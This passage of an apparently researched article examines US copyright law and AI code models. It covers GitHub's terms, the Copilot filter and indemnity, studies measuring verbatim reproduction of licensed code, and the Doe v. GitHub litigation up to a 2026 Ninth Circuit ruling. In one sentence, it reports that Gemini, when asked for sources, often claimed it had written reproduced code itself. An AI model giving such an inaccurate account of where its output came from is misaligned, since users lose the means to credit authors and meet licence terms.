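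| GitHub trains on a copy that a stranger uploaded | Not on the strength of the stranger's agreement, which leaves out underlying content that others created |
| GitHub trains on her private repository | No, except for code that she gives Copilot as input without opting out |
| A Copilot user ships her code without the notice | No; the user must find out whether the code needs a licence and comply with it |

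OpenAI's position matters most for the lawsuit because OpenAI trained Codex. GitHub counts a company as an affiliate only if one controls the other or both are under common control, and its announcement excludes outside model providers. The limit on other people's content matters for large projects such as the Linux kernel, which takes most of its contributions by email and keeps a mirror on GitHub. Many kernel contributors therefore never granted GitHub any rights to that code.

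Under another provision of GitHub's terms, Varga does not have to grant an additional licence even for code she uploads herself, if that code already carries a licence that gives GitHub the permissions it needs. She could argue that the MIT licence does so, and that GitHub therefore holds her code on MIT terms, including the duty to keep her notice. GitHub would answer that it needs permission to omit the notice, which the MIT licence does not give.

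GitHub's provision on public repositories does not license outside companies to train on the code. It leaves "lawful access" unrestricted but does not settle which access is lawful. GitHub does, however, set a condition for its own benefit. If a company with at least 700 million monthly users collects public content from GitHub to train a commercial model, it must drop any terms that would stop GitHub from collecting the company's public data.

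### The filter, the references and the promise to defend

The companies also point to Copilot's optional filter, which checks suggestions against public code on GitHub and blocks matches of about 150 characters. OpenAI argued that the filter makes it even less likely that an ordinary user will receive the plaintiffs' code. The plaintiffs argued that the option would be pointless unless users who leave it off receive matching code. The filter's existence is good evidence that matches occur, but it doesn't show whose code they contain. Even when on, the filter can miss shorter passages, and it may miss a suggestion that closely follows Varga's file but changes her variable names. Blocking a suggestion prevents a copy but doesn't give her credit.

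In 2023, GitHub introduced code references for users who allow matching suggestions. These list the public repositories where matching code appears, with links and any licence GitHub has detected. This comes closer to what the objectors want, because the user can follow the link and copy the notice. But the feature searches only public code on GitHub, so it misses projects hosted elsewhere. Widely copied code may match many repositories with different licences, or with none, and the user has to work out which came first. If the stripped copy of Varga's file is the popular one, the reference may lead to the wrong author. The user also still has to add the notice to their own project.

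In September 2023, Microsoft announced its Copilot Copyright Commitment. It promised to defend commercial customers sued by third parties for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot, and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customer had used the products' built-in filters and other safeguards. The commitment makes companies more willing to buy Copilot and shifts the cost of a mistake to a firm that can afford it, but the original author receives nothing unless she sues.

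GitHub's general terms make no such promise to individual subscribers. GitHub provides output "as-is" and does not guarantee that it is free of intellectual property claims. Users must defend and compensate GitHub for claims arising from output that they put into their own products. So a volunteer who ships a suggestion containing Varga's code without her copyright notice bears the risk, and may not know it.

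### The argument against a new attribution right

The companies' broadest argument is that authors in general would be affected if leaving out a notice counted as removing it. OpenAI argued that nearly every infringement case would then also become a section 1202 case, since people who copy seldom credit the original. A jury found that the song "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and OpenAI said that on the plaintiffs' theory the song's writers would also have violated section 1202 by not naming Gaye. For a code model, OpenAI took the theory to require checking each answer against everything online and attaching the full licence of every work with a similar snippet. That would be impossible, and it could add hundreds of lines of notices to a ten-line function.

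The industry's main worry is money. In Chamber of Progress and Computer & Communications Industry Association's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the two technology groups warned of a "super-copyright" that could stop the development of generative AI, because plaintiffs would seek at least $2,500 for each output. They cited a case in which the defendant had sent 11,516 marketing emails containing material stripped of its notices. The court awarded $2,500 for each:

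11,516 × $2,500 = $28,790,000

Only 11 works were at issue. At the ordinary maximum of $30,000 per work, statutory damages for infringement would have been $330,000, so the award was about 87 times as large. Courts can award more for wilful infringement, but the example shows how quickly a penalty for each copy grows when software makes the copies.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge (2025) supported the same result for the sake of people with far less money. They wrote that GitHub and OpenAI can afford years of litigation, but most people who receive a demand letter cannot. They were concerned about copyright trolls, firms that threaten large numbers of people with weak claims in order to collect settlements. One such firm filed about 2,500 suits in little more than four years. Section 1202 is useful to these firms because it carries high damages and requires no registration.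 The two groups wanted courts to dismiss claims early unless the copy was essentially identical to the original, and they opposed any "freestanding attribution right". A broad reading of section 1202 could also affect programmers directly. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that it was fair use to take apart Sega's game code in order to make compatible cartridges. That process necessarily removed notices, so under a broad reading Accolade might have had to defend a second claim.

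Authors Alliance (2025), a non-profit whose members include novelists, historians and fan fiction writers, was concerned about authors who build on earlier work. One of its advisers, Jonathan Lethem, published an essay on artistic influence that consists of other writers' sentences, without conventional attribution. The group also argued that a compulsory notice can mislead. A novelist's name on a piece of fan fiction may suggest that she approved it, when she may want no connection with it. The group accepted liability for people who unlawfully distribute exact copies or large excerpts without their notices. It classed Copilot's output as new adaptations, a description that suits a generic ring buffer better than a hundred lines of Varga's code.

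The plaintiffs replied that if the law covered only identical copies, a copier could escape liability by changing a single letter. OpenAI agreed that such a test would be wrong, since someone who draws a moustache on a portrait and cuts off the signature has still removed the signature. It objected to extending the rule against removal to newly generated work. The plaintiffs can also point to the statute's knowledge requirement as a safeguard for innocent users. The industry groups answered that judges often don't decide questions of knowledge until the parties have exchanged evidence, by which time the defence has already cost a great deal.

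Authors Alliance's concern about false endorsement is weaker for software, where licences have long dealt with it. The three-clause BSD licence, one of the eleven in the Copilot case, requires users to keep the copyright notice and separately forbids them to use contributors' names to promote derived products. The argument about burden is also weaker for close matches, since GitHub's reference feature already searches for them. A duty to pass on the notice whenever such a search finds a long match would burden the companies far less than the universal search that OpenAI described. The plaintiffs' final complaint sought a broader order, requiring Copilot to include copyright management information "along with any Output".

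## How often models reproduce licensed code, and when that is infringement

Since 2021, researchers have measured how often models produce code that closely matches existing code, and their results range from about 0.01% of outputs to almost 20%. The results differ mostly because the researchers prompted the models differently and counted different things as a match. Long matches appear to be rare in ordinary use. The main exception is a 2026 test in which some coding agents that built whole programs from a description wrote code that largely duplicated the original project.

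Matching code is not necessarily infringing. When US courts compare code, they exclude anything that copyright does not protect, which removes a good deal of the matching code.

### The early measurements

GitHub made the first measurement. Nearly 300 employees used an early version of Copilot in their daily work, and GitHub (2021) searched the resulting 453,780 Python suggestions for passages of at least 60 "words" that also appeared in the training data. Each bracket and punctuation mark counted as a word, and matching code that the user had already typed counted towards the 60. The average line has ten such words, so the threshold was about six lines. The search found 473 matches, or 0.1% of suggestions.

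A GitHub engineer then sorted the matches by hand. Many were near-repeats of another match, for example where Copilot offered much the same code again after the developer typed a comment. Removing the repeats left 185. The engineer set aside 144 because they were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or code that almost anyone would write the same way. The other 41, which GitHub called recitations, made up 0.009% of all suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot.

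The Codex paper relied on this study to say that copying was rare, and put the rate below 0.1%. But the same suggestions support a rate of 0.1%, 0.04% or 0.009%, depending on how much of the sorting one accepts. The lowest figure is probably a little too low, because GitHub removed repeats from the matches but not from the total. The 1% figure in the Copilot lawsuit is higher partly because it counts passages of about 150 characters, which would usually be shorter than six lines.

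Researchers outside the companies had no record of real use, so they prompted models with the beginnings of licensed code. In *Foundation Models and Fair Use*, Henderson, Li and colleagues (2023) gave three OpenAI models the signatures of randomly chosen functions from the Linux kernel, which is licensed under version 2 of the GPL. A signature is the line that states a function's name and inputs. They compared each answer with the kernel code using MossPlus, a plagiarism detector, and counted an overlap of more than 20% as a large match. All three models produced large matches, but in fewer than 1% of samples. The average overlap in those matches was above 45%. One line is a short prompt, so the models had probably retained some kernel code. However, the 20% threshold is low. It comes from university plagiarism checks, where an overlap of that size is a reason for a person to look at the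 work. MossPlus also sometimes reports false matches.

### Tests of later models

Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, ran a much larger test on GPT-4-turbo. They collected Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from 146 popular GitHub repositories with copyleft licences, keeping only those with at least ten lines and a proper description. They sampled 7,347 of these methods and got usable answers for 6,917. The model received each method's signature and description and wrote the code five times. The researchers compared every answer with the original using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores superficial changes and scores similarity from 0 to 1. They treated 0.7 as the threshold for a suspicious match.

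The score was zero for 82.67% of the methods. The average score of the five answers was at least 0.7 for 102 methods (1.48%), and at least one of the five scored 0.7 or more for 232 (3.35%). When the researchers added the rest of the original class to the prompt, these percentages rose to 9.73% and 19.50%.

Some of those matches may be coincidence, because a capable model can write code very similar to a function it has never seen. Colombo and colleagues had no comparison group of unseen code, but Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) built one in *LiCoEval*. They asked WizardCoder, a model with public training data, to complete 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that were not in it. Some answers in the unseen group were nearly identical to the original, and a few had a similarity score of 1, so a high score does not prove copying.

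Xu and colleagues then looked for a combination of features that appeared only when the model had seen the code. They settled on four conditions:

- The original function body has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count based on the decision points in the code, is above 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6.
- At least one comment is identical.

Among the 20,000 functions, 24 answers met all four conditions, and the model had seen all 24 originals. A second round with two models and 20,000 new functions produced 33 more, and again the originals were all code the models had seen. Five experienced developers and three software lawyers compared these 33 answers with the originals without knowing where the code came from. On average, each reviewer ruled out independent creation in 32 cases.

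Xu and colleagues applied this standard to 14 models available in 2024, using 4,187 functions from widely copied files that state their licence. The share of strikingly similar answers ranged from zero for one small model to 2.17% for Codestral. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 2.01% and GPT-4o 1.12%. These rates probably overstate copying of ordinary code, because the median function in the benchmark came from a file found in 54 projects. They may also miss many copies, since an answer that reproduces a function but rewrites its comments does not meet the standard.

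Copyleft functions made up about 27% of the benchmark but only 25 of the 435 matches, or 6%. Some model developers had excluded copyleft code from training, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers then asked each model for the licence of the code it had reproduced. GPT-4o gave the correct licence for 74% of its matches, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 gave it for none. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified any copyleft licence correctly, in two cases out of five.

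Assistants that search the web can offer links instead, but these may not show where the code came from. Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, gave Microsoft's Bing CoPilot and Google's Gemini coding tasks in six programming languages and checked 1,520 links by hand. They judged 66% of Bing CoPilot's links relevant and 28% of Gemini's. Both assistants find links after writing the code, so even a relevant link is not a record of the model's source. When the researchers asked Gemini for its sources, it often replied that it had written the code itself.

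The newest evidence concerns coding agents, which can write whole programs. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, a benchmark from Meta, took 186 public repositories and described in plain language what each program should do. Agents running 13 recent models then built each program from the description, without internet access and without seeing the original code. To measure copying, the researchers took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the generated code and calculated the share that also occurred in the original:

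containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

where G₁₂ is the collection of runs in the generated code and R₁₂ the collection in the original repository.

Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% containment on 30 of the 186 projects, Claude Opus 5 on 25 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24. These three models exceeded 75% on 13, 10 and 8 projects respectively, and each exceeded 97% on at least one. Kimi K3 exceeded 50% on four projects and Claude Sonnet 5 on two. The other eight models' highest scores ranged from 11% to 33%.

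Among those eight models, GPT-5.6 Sol built 61% of the projects successfully, against 65% for Fable 5, yet its containment never exceeded 15%. A programmer can therefore follow the descriptions without reproducing the original wording, so a score of 98% is strong evidence of memorisation. Because the agents were offline, the code almost certainly came from the models' weights. Copying did not reliably help, as Fable 5 did no better on the projects where its code overlapped heavily with the original than on the rest.

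| Test | Model | Prompt | What counted as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Early Copilot | Employees' own Python work | A shared passage of 60 "words" | 0.1%; 0.009% after sorting by hand |
| Henderson and colleagues | Three OpenAI models | Signature of a Linux kernel function | Overlap above 20% | Below 1% |
| Colombo and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Signature and description of a Java method | Similarity of 0.7 or more | 1.48% on average; 3.35% for the closest of five answers |
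| Colombo and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | The same, with the rest of the class | Similarity of 0.7 or more | 9.73% on average; 19.50% for the closest of five answers |
| Xu and colleagues | 14 models of 2024 | The code before a Python function's body | Four conditions, including an identical comment | 0% to 2.17% |
| Ding and colleagues | 13 models of 2026 | Description of a whole program | More than half of all 12-token runs | 0% to 16% of projects |

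### Why the rates differ

The prompt has the largest measured effect. In the Java tests, adding the rest of the class to the prompt multiplied the number of suspicious methods by about six. Among methods that had already proved easy to reproduce, adding even getters and setters, the trivial methods that read or change one value, raised the share above the threshold from 4.12% to 9.66%. A programmer who accepts one copied method may therefore be more likely to receive another.

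GitHub found, on the other hand, that Copilot recited most often at the start of a file, where it had little context. These findings are compatible, because the most probable continuation of an almost empty file is something popular, while a file containing half of somebody's class may lead the model to produce the other half. Original code in the file makes both less likely. The highest rates come from prompts that most users would never write, which is also what OpenAI argued about the Copilot plaintiffs' examples. The 2023 benchmark *CodeIPPrompt* used prompts designed to draw out licensed code and found violations in every model it covered. Colombo and colleagues report that the probability of a violation was above 50%. Xu and colleagues objected to the benchmark's premise that models should never output licensed code, since open source licences allow reuse on conditions.

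GitHub's results also support the Copilot plaintiffs' allegation that models reproduce code more often when it is common in the training data. All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred.

Temperature is a setting that controls how far the software departs from the model's most probable token. If the model assigns a score zᵢ to each possible token, the probability of choosing token i at temperature T is

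pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose a model has nearly memorised a 100-token passage and, at temperature 1, gives the correct next token a probability of 99% at every step, with one alternative. It reproduces the whole passage 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At temperature 2 the 99% falls to about 91%, and the chance of an exact copy falls below 0.01%. Colombo and colleagues measured a much smaller effect. Among the methods most prone to copying, the number with at least one suspicious answer fell only from 156 to 132. This may be because JPlag still counts a copy with small changes, and because a strongly memorised passage may have probabilities even closer to 100%. High temperatures also tend to produce worse code. Asking the model not to copy any known implementation made no significant difference.

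At temperature 0 the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so five attempts differ little from one. The share of methods with at least one suspicious answer in five attempts was 2.05% at temperature 0 and 3.35% at temperature 1, but the share with a suspicious average was slightly higher at temperature 0 (1.89% against 1.48%). A "worst of five" rate therefore partly reflects the number of attempts.

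The measured rate also depends on how long and how exact a match must be. Short passages can match by chance, so a low length threshold gives a high rate. An exact measure can miss real copying. If an agent copied a file and changed every twelfth token, almost 92% of the tokens would be unchanged, but containment would be zero because every 12-token run would include a change. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that researchers cannot extract word for word. The low scores of the eight other models in Meta's test therefore do not rule out lightly edited copies.

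Studies also differ in how they treat boilerplate. GitHub discarded 144 of 185 distinct matches, or 78%, as too repetitive or ordinary to count. Bifolco and colleagues excluded snippets that could appear on the web by chance, which removed everything Bing CoPilot had written for 103 of their 278 tasks. Two people judged each snippet separately and agreed about 80% of the time, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Any rate that excludes boilerplate depends on judgements like these.

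### From a small rate to many copies

GitHub's lowest figure still implies a large number of copies. If each of the 1.2 million users in the Copilot plaintiffs' damages estimate received one recitation every ten weeks, the weekly total would be

1,200,000 ÷ 10 = 120,000,

or about 6.2 million a year. GitHub gave a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks between recitations, which corresponds to between about 92,000 and 171,000 a week. For one programmer who uses the tool for 50 weeks a year, the expected number is five. The chance of receiving at least one is above 99% (1 − e⁻⁵), if recitations arrive independently.

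These figures illustrate scale and do not estimate current use. They are based on the assumption that all users code like GitHub's and Microsoft's own staff, and the trial took place before Copilot required a minimum amount of content in a file. Many of the 120,000 would also be copies of the same few popular passages. Even if the total is large, the risk could therefore be negligible for most individual developers but substantial for the company that answers for all the users.

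### How a US court decides

A developer who sues for infringement has to prove that the defendant copied her code and that what the defendant took was protected and substantial. The experiments mostly address copying. Someone who writes the same code independently does not infringe. To prove copying, she can show that the defendant had access to her code and that the two versions are similar. Published datasets make access easy to prove, but most large companies keep their training data secret. Without proof of access, she has to show that the versions are so strikingly similar that independent creation is not a realistic explanation. Xu and colleagues tried to express this standard in numbers.

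The best-known method for deciding when reproduced code infringes copyright comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). An Altai employee had copied part of a Computer Associates program. Altai accepted liability for that version and had other programmers rewrite the copied part without seeing the original. The appeal concerned the rewrite, which had different text but a similar structure. The Second Circuit set out the three-step abstraction-filtration-comparison test and upheld the finding that the rewrite did not infringe.

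In the abstraction step, the court describes the plaintiff's program at several levels, from its general purpose down to the individual lines. In the filtration step, it removes whatever copyright does not protect at each level, including ideas, public domain material, and elements dictated by efficiency or by outside factors such as hardware, compatibility or ordinary programming practice. In the comparison step, it decides whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

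The method varies among US courts. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, uses its own two-part similarity test, but it too separates out unprotected elements first. When a task leaves programmers few choices, the court may require the works to be virtually identical before it finds infringement. Henderson and colleagues quote the *Altai* court's admission that the limits of protection for program structure are "not completely clear".

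### The test applied to a short function

Suppose Varga's file contains this function, which adds a sensor reading to the buffer:

```c
/* Drop the oldest reading: a stale one is worse than none. */
int rb_push(struct ring *r, int v)
{
    int lost = 0;
    if (r->count == r->size) {
        r->tail = (r->tail + 1) % r->size;
        r->count--;
        lost = 1;
    }
    r->data[r->head] = v;
    r->head = (r->head + 1) % r->size;
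    r->count++;
    if (lost && ++r->drops % 64 == 0)
        log_line("64 more readings gone. Is the reader asleep?");
    return lost;
}
```

At the most general level, the function keeps the latest readings. The next level is its method, which uses an array, two positions that move round it, and a count. The third level is the order of the steps and the decision to warn about lost readings. The lowest level is the text of the code.

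| Element | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Overwriting the oldest entry when the buffer is full | Removed, because it is a method |
| `(r->head + 1) % r->size` | Removed under the merger doctrine |
| The names `head`, `tail`, `count` and `data` | Removed, because programmers conventionally use them for this task |
| Passing a pointer to the buffer as the first argument | Removed as ordinary practice in C |
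| Making room before writing the new value | Probably removed, because few other orders make sense |
| Warning only after every 64th loss | The idea is removed; the way she coded it is arguable |
| The wording of the comment and the warning | Kept, because nothing in the task dictates it |

Now suppose a model outputs the function without the comment, the `lost` variable or the warning, and with no return value. Nine of its ten lines are identical to lines in Varga's version. A plagiarism detector would flag it, but after filtration there is almost nothing left to compare. Copyright can protect an arrangement of unprotected parts, so she could argue that her combination of ordinary elements is original, but a function this short leaves little room for that argument.

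If the model also returns her comment and warning word for word, it has copied something she chose freely. The identical joke about a sleeping reader would be excellent evidence that the code came from her. She might still lose, because a court could consider two short sentences too trivial a part of her program for copying them to be infringement. She has a much stronger case if the model returns her whole file, with dozens of such comments and messages and the same division into functions.

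Copying even a few lines of code verbatim can infringe copyright if a court considers them original and the amount more than trivial. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found that Google had infringed by copying `rangeCheck`, a nine-line Java function, and the Federal Circuit upheld that finding in 2014.

### Which of the measured matches would survive

GitHub's hand-sorting was a rough version of filtration. The prime numbers and the Greek alphabet are not anyone's expression, and code with only one natural form falls under the merger doctrine, so claims over most of the 144 matches GitHub set aside would probably fail in court. The 41 recitations are stronger candidates for infringement, but a claim over at least one would fail because it was the text of the GPL, which anyone may copy verbatim. Another closely followed coursework for a robotics class, where students' solutions may share a structure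 because the teacher supplied it.

Many of the Linux kernel matches would be weak evidence of infringement, because the hardware and the kernel's own interfaces dictate much of what a driver or a memory routine looks like. A 20% overlap could consist entirely of code dictated in this way. The matches with much higher overlap would need individual examination.

Colombo and colleagues' main example of a suspicious Java method is `minimumBribes`, for which GPT-4-turbo produced code with a similarity score of 1.0, including the message "Too chaotic". The method solves a well-known exercise on the practice site HackerRank, which requires that exact message and also accounts for the method's name. Thousands of people have published similar solutions. The example probably shows memorisation, but the repository's owner would have a weak claim. The whole-class matches raise another problem, because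 the surrounding code already fixes the names and types that the missing method must use.

Xu and colleagues' matches would probably have a stronger claim to copyright protection, since each involves a longer, more complex function and at least one identical comment, and programmers word comments freely. But an identical comment may be as plain as "return the result", and the lawyers on the panel judged whether copying had occurred, not whether the copied part was protected. The 0% to 2% range is therefore best read as a rate of likely copying from popular files, and the rate of copying protected code is probably somewhat lower. Emanuilov and Margoni's *Forget Me Not* similarly concludes that, under EU law, some of Copilot's known reproductions were original, expressive code that copyright plausibly protects.

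The strongest candidates for infringement are the whole programs in Meta's test. Where more than three quarters of an agent's code consists of passages from the original project, the overlap is likely to extend well beyond stock phrases to the names, messages and division of work that a programmer chooses across many files. The three Claude models with the most matches produced only 31 such cases in 558 attempts. Containment measures the share of the agent's code that came from the original, whereas a court would consider how much of the original was taken. If an agent writes 3,000 lines and 75% of them match a project of 7,360 lines, the median size in the benchmark, it has reproduced about 31% of that project, which would still be a substantial amount in most cases.

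Infringement is harder to prove when the text of the code is not copied. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) attributes this largely to courts' refusal to protect algorithms and similar elements. If an agent rewrote Varga's program in another language and kept only its design, its output would not count as a match in any of these experiments, and Varga would have to rely on the kind of argument that failed in *Altai*.

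Copying a substantial part of protected code infringes copyright only if it was done without permission and no defence applies. Most of the matches Xu and colleagues found were with permissively licensed code, so the dispute over them is more about the missing notice than the copied code.

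## Whether omitting the author's notice is unlawful removal

Open source licences already let strangers use the code, so most open source authors who find their code in a model's output have lost little more than their notice. Section 1202(b) is the one rule in American law aimed at that loss, and the Copilot plaintiffs built their case on it. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected their main theory, that a model removes a notice when it writes out licensed code without one. The court did not decide whether a company breaks the rule by stripping notices from its training data, and other courts have let claims of that kind proceed.

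### What section 1202(b) prohibits

Section 1202(b) applies to people who act "without the authority of the copyright owner or the law". It contains three prohibitions, each with its own mental element.

| Prohibition | What the person does | What the person must intend or know | Example with Varga's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Removes or alters copyright management information | They do it intentionally | An engineer runs a script that deletes her opening comment |
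| (b)(2) | Distributes copyright management information, or imports it to distribute | They know that somebody removed or altered it without authority | A company ships her file under a notice that it knows somebody has changed to another name |
| (b)(3) | Distributes works or copies of works, imports them to distribute, or performs works publicly | They know that somebody removed or altered the information without authority | A company publishes a dataset containing her file, knowing that somebody stripped the comment |

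A company can break the third rule without removing anything itself if it knows that somebody else did. A licence can supply the owner's authority to remove the notice. Varga's MIT licence does not, because it requires users to keep the notice, but GitHub's terms of April 2026 may well give that authority to GitHub and Microsoft, since users who upload code now waive their right to attribution from both companies. The authority of "the law" is vaguer, and a company can argue that fair use provides it.

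The person must also have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would help or hide an infringement. Lawyers call the two requirements together double scienter, and Debevoise's *Journalists' Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024) describes this as a difficult standard that has defeated several claims over AI training. An engineer who deletes Varga's comment on purpose meets the first requirement, but she can still say that she did it because header comments are repetitive and bad for the model, without thinking about infringement.

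The Ninth Circuit interpreted the second part strictly in *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018). CoreLogic's software dropped embedded data, including data that could identify the photographer, from property photographs that estate agents uploaded. Two photographers sued, and the court held that they needed evidence, such as a past pattern of conduct, that the company knew or should have known that infringement was a probable result, not just that somebody might later infringe more easily.

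Both sides can use measurements of copying by code models on this point. A company with over a million users can be nearly certain that some of them will receive a long passage of someone's code, but it has no comparable reason to expect that any will receive Varga's code. *Stevens* leaves room to argue over whether this general knowledge is enough.

None of the three prohibitions explicitly requires anyone to add a notice. Commentators have disagreed for some time about whether they imply such a duty. Bersh (2026), in *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, reads section 1202 as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its management information too. Crouch (2024), in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, considered claims under (b)(1) among the weakest brought against AI companies. The Copilot case depended largely on the difference between a duty to leave existing notices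 in place and a duty to include them in copies.

### Judge Tigar's requirement of identical copies

In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claims about false information (section 1202(a)) and distributing altered information (section 1202(b)(2)), according to the research project Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The claims under (b)(1) and (b)(3) initially survived.

The companies then asked him to rule on their earlier argument that section 1202(b) applies only when someone removes information from an identical copy of a work, and in January 2024 he agreed. The developers had alleged that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy and "even more often" a modification. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains that he relied on this admission in dismissing the claims. He allowed the developers to try again.

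The identical-copy requirement came out of disputes unrelated to software. In *Kirk Kara v. Western Stone & Metal* (2020), a jeweller accused a competitor of copying its engagement rings without the copyright mark engraved on them. The federal judge in California reasoned that the competitor had made similar rings, rather than making identical ones and removing the mark. For rings, identity is a sensible clue to how the second one was made. It works much less well as a rule, because somebody who copies a file, deletes the notice and changes one line has plainly removed the notice, even though the two files are not identical.

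On 24 June 2024 Judge Tigar again dismissed the section 1202(b) claims, this time with prejudice, so the developers could not simply rewrite them as they had in their second amended complaint. The contract claims survived. The developers had cited research on how models memorise text, but the judge noted that, according to that research, Copilot rarely emits memorised code unless prompted with a long excerpt close to the training data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), a post on a blog that follows AI copyright suits, called the result no surprise.

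It was also unclear what the output had to be identical to. The companies had argued in the district court that only a complete copy would count. Under that standard, a model could return all of Varga's `rb_push` function, including the comment and the joke about the sleeping reader, without creating liability, because the function is only one part of ring_buffer.c. The amended complaint included an example in which Copilot offered an exact copy of one of Doe 5's tests, but a test is a small part of a project, so the example could not have met that standard.

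Several other district judges had refused to require identical copies. On 27 September 2024 Judge Tigar certified his order for immediate appeal, which federal law allows when a controlling legal question is open to real disagreement. Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, noted that the appeal was among the first of its kind in an AI copyright case. The Ninth Circuit accepted it on 19 December (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case*, 2025).

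### The companies abandon the rule

In their appeal briefs, the companies no longer defended the rule that had won them the case. OpenAI wrote that a copy need not be completely identical, and GitHub and Microsoft disclaimed any "rigid identicality requirement". They argued instead that differences between the copy and the original are strong evidence that nobody removed the notice.

The developers' lawyers, Saveri, Young, Butterick and colleagues (2025), argued in *Appellants' Reply Brief* that this concession should have ended the appeal, because the certified question was whether liability was limited to identical copies and both sides now answered no. They also objected that the companies had never made the evidence argument in the district court, and that it raised factual questions about how Copilot works, which an appeal court should not be the first to answer.

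This complaint about tactics was fair but never likely to decide the case. An appeal of this kind covers the whole order, so the court may address any question the order fairly includes. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, described the panel that heard argument on 11 February 2026 as sceptical of the developers.

### The Ninth Circuit's opinion

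Judge Eric Miller wrote the opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit. The companies first argued that the developers lacked standing, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury or face a real threat of one. They said that nobody had received the developers' code except the developers themselves, who had prompted Copilot with it. The court disagreed, because the developers had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. In describing the complaint, the court mentioned allegations that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies of its training code, that the possibility of this "is only increasing as the model scales", and that Copilot had reproduced some of the named plaintiffs' code almost verbatim.

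A risk of future harm is generally enough to seek an injunction but not damages. The finding therefore let the developers sue, but it did not establish that they could have collected $2,500 for each missing notice.

The developers then lost on the output theory. The court relied on the complaint's description of Copilot as a model that identifies statistical patterns in code and supplies the most likely completion. It reasoned that Copilot therefore creates new works that never contained the developers' notices, so there was nothing to remove from them. John Lee (2026), head of intellectual property policy at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, quotes the central passage in *Doe v. Github*, which requires plaintiffs to allege that the defendants removed or altered the information "from copies of existing protected works". Showing that a similar or derivative work lacks the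 notice is not enough without facts that show removal. Lee's association had filed a brief supporting the companies, but the opinion's introduction gives the same reasoning.

The ruling defeats the (b)(3) claim as well as the (b)(1) claim, because a distributor is liable under (b)(3) only if somebody has already removed or altered the information, and the developers had not shown that anyone had.

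The developers might then have relied on the loss of notices before training, but the court found that they had forfeited this input theory by not raising it properly in time. In the words of Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not "sufficiently put the court on notice" that they wanted to pursue it. Their complaint of November 2022 had alleged that the companies removed notices while incorporating code into Copilot, but the argument before Judge Tigar was about output. On appeal, OpenAI maintained that the input theory was not before the court at all. The developers insisted in the *Appellants' Reply Brief* that the companies had deleted notices either while preparing the training data or "at the back-end", when Copilot produced an answer.

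A forfeited argument sets no precedent, so another developer can still raise the input theory in California. The statute gives copyright plaintiffs three years to sue. That limit is a serious obstacle to claims over the first Codex, whose data OpenAI collected in 2020, and a smaller one to claims over recently trained models.

The developers do not appear to have asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the ordinary deadline for doing so passed on 30 September 2026. Unless they obtained an extension, they have until 15 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

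### What happened to the identical-copy rule

The Ninth Circuit affirmed Judge Tigar's result without adopting his rule. It relied instead on the words "remove or alter", and the two approaches can lead to opposite outcomes in the same case.

| Reading of section 1202(b) | A programmer copies Varga's file, deletes the notice and renames one variable | A model generates her whole file word for word, without the notice |
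|---|---|---|
| Judge Tigar (2024): the copy must be identical | No violation | Possible violation |
| Ninth Circuit (2026): somebody must remove the notice from an existing copy | Possible violation | No violation without facts that show removal |
| Bersh (2026): anyone who copies the work must copy the notice too | Possible violation | Possible violation |

Outside AI, the ruling's new test protects authors better than the old one, because a copier can no longer escape liability by making small changes. But it makes claims against code models harder to win, since even a perfect match no longer suffices. Some early summaries are therefore wrong to describe the ruling as a win for "identicality".

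According to Lee, the court still recognised that similar works are not automatically immune and that similarities can be circumstantial evidence of removal. In an earlier Ninth Circuit example, *Friedman v. Live Nation* (2016), a photographer found his pictures of the hip-hop group Run-DMC on merchandise without his notices. The pictures were identical to published versions that carried the notices, and the court thought a jury could infer from this that Live Nation had known of the removal.

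The inference from similarity to removal is weaker with a model. The only plausible way to put somebody's photograph on a T-shirt is to start from a copy of it. If a model returns Varga's file word for word, that is excellent evidence that the file was in the training data, and the conditions that Xu and colleagues worked out for their benchmark could help to prove it. But the match fits several explanations for her missing comment equally well. The company may have deleted the comment, it may have trained on a copy that a stranger had already stripped, or the model may have learned the comment and begun its answer below it. Only the first is removal by the company. A developer who wants to rely on similarity after this ruling will need further evidence to tell these explanations apart, such as a cleaning script or an employee's description of one.

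### Objections to the ruling

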